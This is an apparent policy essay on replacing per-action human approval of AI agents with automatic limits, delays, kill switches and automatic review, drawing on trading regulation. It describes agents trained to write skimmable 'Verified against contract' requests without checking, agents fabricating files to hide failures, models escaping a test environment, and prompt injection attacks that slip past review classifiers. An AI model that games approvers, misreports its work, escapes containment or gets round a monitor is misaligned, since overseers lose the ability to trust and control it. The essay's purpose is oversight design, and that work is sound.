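An agent can also influence the approver's decisions. Feng and colleagues ask whether an agent with goals contrary to its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. In their 2026 paper on overseers, Mitchell and colleagues describe how something similar could happen without hostile intent. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's reactions, including whether they approve. If tired people approve requests that are short, confident and easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as successes, training will produce more such requests, which are harder to examine and so get examined even less.

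The developer of the shop's agent might find that clerks approve payments faster when the request begins "Verified against contract". Training could then lead the agent to use that phrase more often, whether or not it has checked the contract. Nobody would have designed the agent to deceive, and each month's approval rate would look like an improvement.

The paper presents this loop as a risk and doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed product, but it cites separate evidence for parts of it. Users tend to prefer and trust models that agree with them, and some agents have concealed failures, for example by fabricating a file they couldn't find. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality, such as whether approvers catch planted errors, before using the approvals in training. A regulator could take the simpler precaution of requiring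 the approval screen to get the payee, amount and account history directly from the payment system, so that the agent can't choose how to describe them.

### What a gate can prove

For a legal test, the safest conclusion from an approval requirement is only that the agent cannot take the covered actions alone. If a shop's bank requires an employee to confirm every transfer above $5,000, the shop can show that its agent cannot make such a transfer alone, and an inspector can verify this by having the agent try. The requirement doesn't show that the agent has little autonomy, because the agent still chooses suppliers, negotiates with them, writes to customers and decides what the employee sees.

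An approval gate also doesn't show what the agent could do without it. If a law excused agents with gates from safety testing, a shop could deploy an untested agent and later remove the gate to save staff time. The agent's abilities would be the same, but nobody would have tested how it uses them without approval. The law would have to require that testing before the gate is removed, or prevent the shop from removing the gate on its own.

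## What could a law require instead of approval for each action?

When software acts too fast for anyone to approve its actions, a law can require automatic limits, as US stock market regulation does. By 2010, trading programs could send more than 1,000 orders a second to American exchanges. Some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name with no checks beforehand, a practice known as "naked" access. In November of that year, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ended the practice by requiring brokers to use software that rejects any order above a preset limit, rather than requiring a person to approve orders.

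### The market access rule

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that financial controls "must be automated and applied on a pre-trade basis". As further support for the rule, which it had proposed in January 2010, it cited the crash of 6 May 2010, when prices fell more than 5 per cent in minutes and then recovered.

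A broker's software must reject orders that look like mistakes, either because the price or size is implausible or because they repeat earlier orders. The broker must also cap the total exposure of each customer and of the firm itself. The cap applies to orders when the trading program enters them, because a fast program could far exceed a limit that counted only completed trades. For the same reason, a spending limit on an agent should count payments when the agent submits them, not when the bank settles them.

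The SEC also addressed customers who trade on several exchanges. A broker that allows a customer $1 million across five exchanges may set a limit of $200,000 at each, but may not raise one limit because the customer has left another unused. A law on agents could similarly divide one total limit among a deployer's ten agents, so that the deployer can't claim the full amount for each.

Brokers choose their own figures, which must be reasonable for their business. Checks for fraud and market manipulation can happen after the trade. Every year, brokers must review their controls, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. The chief executive therefore answers for the system as a whole, without anyone having to answer for each order.

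### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million when it had to rely on people instead of automatic limits to stop faulty trades. In July 2012 a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that no longer tracked how many shares it had traded. On 1 August the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

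The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a large position building up, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limits and lagged as trading increased. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account involved, but no software enforced it. Knight kept trading while engineers looked for the cause, and they made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked.

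The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had monitoring and a limit, but no automatic link between them and no written procedure for stopping. A law that relies on live supervision of agents should require both the automatic link and the written procedure.

### Warnings that a trader could click through

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion by mistake. The trading software combined automatic limits with human approval. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, it produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up that displayed 18 lines at a time. Of these warnings, 65 were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader overrode without having to read them all.

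The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares that it should not have, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped the whole order, but Citigroup didn't have one.

Soft blocks can work better than this. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, recommends that staff follow written steps before releasing a blocked order and record their reasons for a supervisor to review. FINRA says common failures include setting unreasonable limits, exempting some types of order, forgetting to reverse temporary increases, and relying on a vendor's controls without understanding them. Lofchie's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations*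 describes a firm that set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective" and disrupted markets at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014.

These cases show how limits fail, but not how many errors they prevent, because regulators investigate the orders that get through. The Citigroup order is a rare case with figures for both what was blocked and what got through. Hard blocks stopped 57 per cent of its value.

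The EU has similar rules under MiFID II, its main law on investment markets, which took effect in January 2018. Markets Media explained beforehand that firms giving customers direct electronic access must keep them within preset trading and credit thresholds and monitor their trading. More detailed EU rules require a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders. They also require a counter that switches a trading system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on. The counter would suit AI agents well because it would require a human decision when something unusual has happened, such as 200 refunds in an hour.

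### Seven alternatives

A law on agents could use any of these methods, along with several that traders have less use for.

| Requirement | What it can prevent | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | An unsuitable goal or method | A few minutes per task | The plan leaves out the harmful detail, or the agent departs from it |
| Fixed limits on permissions and spending | Anything beyond the limit | Legitimate exceptions have to wait | Harm stays under the limit, or the deployer sets it too high |
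| Isolated working environment | Effects outside the environment | No use for work that must reach outsiders | The agent gets out, or the harm leaves with the finished work |
| Delay with a right to cancel | Harm that someone notices in time | Everyone waits | Nobody looks |
| Automatic review | Actions that a model recognises as dangerous | Computing costs and false alarms | The reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent |
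| Live supervision | Further harm once it has begun | Staff time for as long as the agent runs | People react too slowly |
| Audit afterwards | Repetition of a mistake | Staff time for each case in the sample | The first harm has already happened |

Plan approval works best when software can enforce the plan. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans, which suggests they consider them carefully, but approving a plan to "refund customers whose teapots arrived broken" doesn't limit what the agent does next. If an employee approves refunds for 300 named orders, up to $40 each, to the original card and by Friday, the payment system can reject everything else, and the agent can pay out at most $12,000.

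Isolation works very well for drafting documents or testing code, but only if the agent cannot escape. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports.

A delay helps only if someone who would recognise the problem is told about it. If the shop holds a payment for 24 hours and tells nobody, the fraudster only has to wait a day. When a supplier's bank details change, for example, the shop should notify its existing contact at the supplier. Banks already use delays to check for fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had up to 72 hours longer than usual to investigate a payment they suspect is fraudulent.

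A small random audit is likely to catch common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If the agent miscalculates one refund in 20, an auditor who checks 60 at random has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. But only six of the shop's 900 daily refunds are harmful, so the same sample has only a 33 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

### Officials who put accountability first

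Financial regulators have begun to apply the trading precedent to AI. In May 2026, as Alexander reported, Bank of England and FSB officials warned that human oversight of individual outputs is inadequate for managing generative AI. They wanted banks to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as banks did before adopting AI. Industry members said in February that a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

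In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, called a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic" and said that firms may need better accountability frameworks (Breeden, 2026). Breeden also worried that many trading agents might react to the same event in the same way. An approver at one bank could not see this happening, and Breeden raised the possibility of kill switches that would halt trading across a whole market.

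GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, asked the FSB in July to avoid any wording that might require "human oversight" in all circumstances. For lower-risk uses, it preferred automated controls and alerts to manual steps that add no value. Its members would save money this way, which is a reason to treat its position with caution. In its final guidance, the FSB still tells firms to set triggers for human approval.

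Accountability is a better substitute for approval at a bank than at a small shop, because a bank has supervisors who inspect it and capital to pay for its mistakes. A small shop has no such supervisor and might go bankrupt after one large claim. If an agent sends a customer's details to a stranger, accountability doesn't help the customer unless somebody finds out.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could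 cost the company $20 million a day.

Serious incidents include interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding something from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm. Read literally, this last category could cover much ordinary misbehaviour, and a company would have to report all of it within 15 days.

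The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The shop is far below both figures. In the TechTarget interview, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says that the bill targets frontier developers and the first companies to build on their models. She also says that some customers already ask vendors for similar powers in their contracts. A shutdown could still stop the shop's agent with half the day's orders unfilled. Under the bill, the department must consider requiring a way to switch operations to a backup system.

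Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair on 18 November, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends.

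A kill switch limits how long a failure lasts, so it helps most against failures that continue, like Knight's. Even a perfect one would not replace approval of an $18,000 payment, because the money would be gone before anyone used the switch.

### Automatic review becomes the default

Automatic review has moved fastest in commercial products. Anthropic's auto mode was an option in Claude Code in March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and Anthropic stopped charging those customers for the extra computing. Large organisations still had to opt in. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individual and team plans.

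If a law required human approval of certain actions, a deployer that left the new default unchanged could break it without making any decision.

In auto mode, the classifier still isn't allowed to approve some actions. It should never approve sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes how three customers limit auto mode. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers ban the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto turns auto mode off for work on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic published these accounts to promote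 the product, so they are poor evidence that it is safe, but they show that enthusiastic users still reserve some decisions for themselves.

OpenAI's Codex offers Auto-review alongside a "Full Access" mode. In July 2026, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test both companies' products with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 per cent of attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.8 per cent with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70 per cent. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Claude models without it, so the test is weak evidence of which company has the better reviewer. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

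### Can software count as the human?

Software cannot satisfy a requirement that "a human reviews and approves" an action, such as the one in SB 833. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision that one model makes and another checks is still solely automated. Under looser wording such as "effective human oversight", a company could argue that its staff oversee the agent by writing the reviewing model's rules and auditing the results.

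There is a good case for allowing this. If the law is meant to stop dangerous actions, it is hard to justify requiring a person who catches 13.6 per cent of them when software catches 89 per cent. Software is also easier to test, because an inspector could run thousands of planted requests past an automatic reviewer in an afternoon.

One good objection to automatic review is that the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. Adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate but independent errors would cut this to 1 per cent, while adding an exact copy would leave it at 10 per cent. With two models trained on similar data, the rate would fall somewhere in between, and a forged invoice that deceives the agent may well deceive its reviewer. Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier that reviews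 its actions. A law could go further and require a check against another source, such as the bank's record of who owns an account.

When many shops use the same classifier as a reviewer, its mistakes also endanger all of them, whereas a careless clerk endangers only one. A fraudster can practise on a private copy until they find wording that gets past the classifier, then use that wording on every shop that relies on it.

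The second answer is that a classifier can't be held responsible as a clerk can, because it can't be disciplined or give evidence. The market access rule partly addresses this by requiring the chief executive to certify the controls each year, but that doesn't ensure that a person considered a dismissed worker's case.

The alternative should depend on why the law requires human approval. For supplier payments, the aim is to prevent loss, so a legislature could accept automatic review if it passes an independent test and a named manager is responsible for it. For dismissals and loan refusals, the person affected needs someone who can listen to them and change the result, so automatic review should only supplement human approval.

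### A combined rule for the shop

The shop could combine these methods and reserve its employees' attention for the decisions where it helps most. Suppose the law requires four layers of protection, and the day's 20 harmful actions divide among them as follows.

| Layer | What it means at the shop | Harmful actions covered | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | The agent cannot email personal details to an address that isn't on the order | 7 | 7 |
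| Automatic limits | No second payment of the same invoice, no refund above the price paid, no stock change of more than 90 per cent at once | 3 | 3 |
| Delay | A refund to a different card waits 24 hours while the shop texts the customer | 4 | 2 |
| Human approval | A clerk approves payments above $5,000 and smaller payments to new accounts | 3 | Depends on the clerk |
| None | Everything else | 3 | 0 |

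The clerk gets 30 requests a day, 20 for large payments and 10 for smaller ones to new accounts. At five minutes each, they take two and a half hours, which leaves time to call a supplier on the number already on file. Under the earlier arrangement, a sorting step sent 218 requests to a person, which took more than seven hours at two minutes each.

If the clerk's catch rate is *c*, the combined rule stops 12 + 3*c* harmful actions a day, and the earlier arrangement stops 18*c*. At a catch rate of 50 per cent, the combined rule stops 13.5 and the earlier arrangement stops 9. The earlier arrangement does better only if the clerk catches more than 80 per cent while reviewing 218 requests, a higher rate than any human catch rate in the experiments on approval.

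The division of harmful actions is made up, and it favours the combined rule because most of the harmful emails break one simple ban. A real shop would have to find its own bans and limits by studying past mistakes. Bans also inconvenience honest customers, such as someone who writes from a new email address and would have to log in to see their order.

The law would need to control who can loosen these protections, since a limit that anyone can raise soon stops restricting anything. A named manager should have to give a written reason for each increase, and the limit should return to its old value at the end of the day. The bank or payment system should enforce the limits on money, so that neither the agent nor a hurried employee can switch them off. The same manager could certify the arrangement once a year, after an inspector has planted test requests among the clerk's 30.

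A law could make it a strict offence to break a ban or an automatic limit, and apply a duty of care to the clerk's decisions. No layer covers the remaining three harmful actions, such as an email that goes to the right customer but contains someone else's address. The shop will learn about these only from complaints and audits, and it should have to add a new ban or limit when the same mistake keeps happening.
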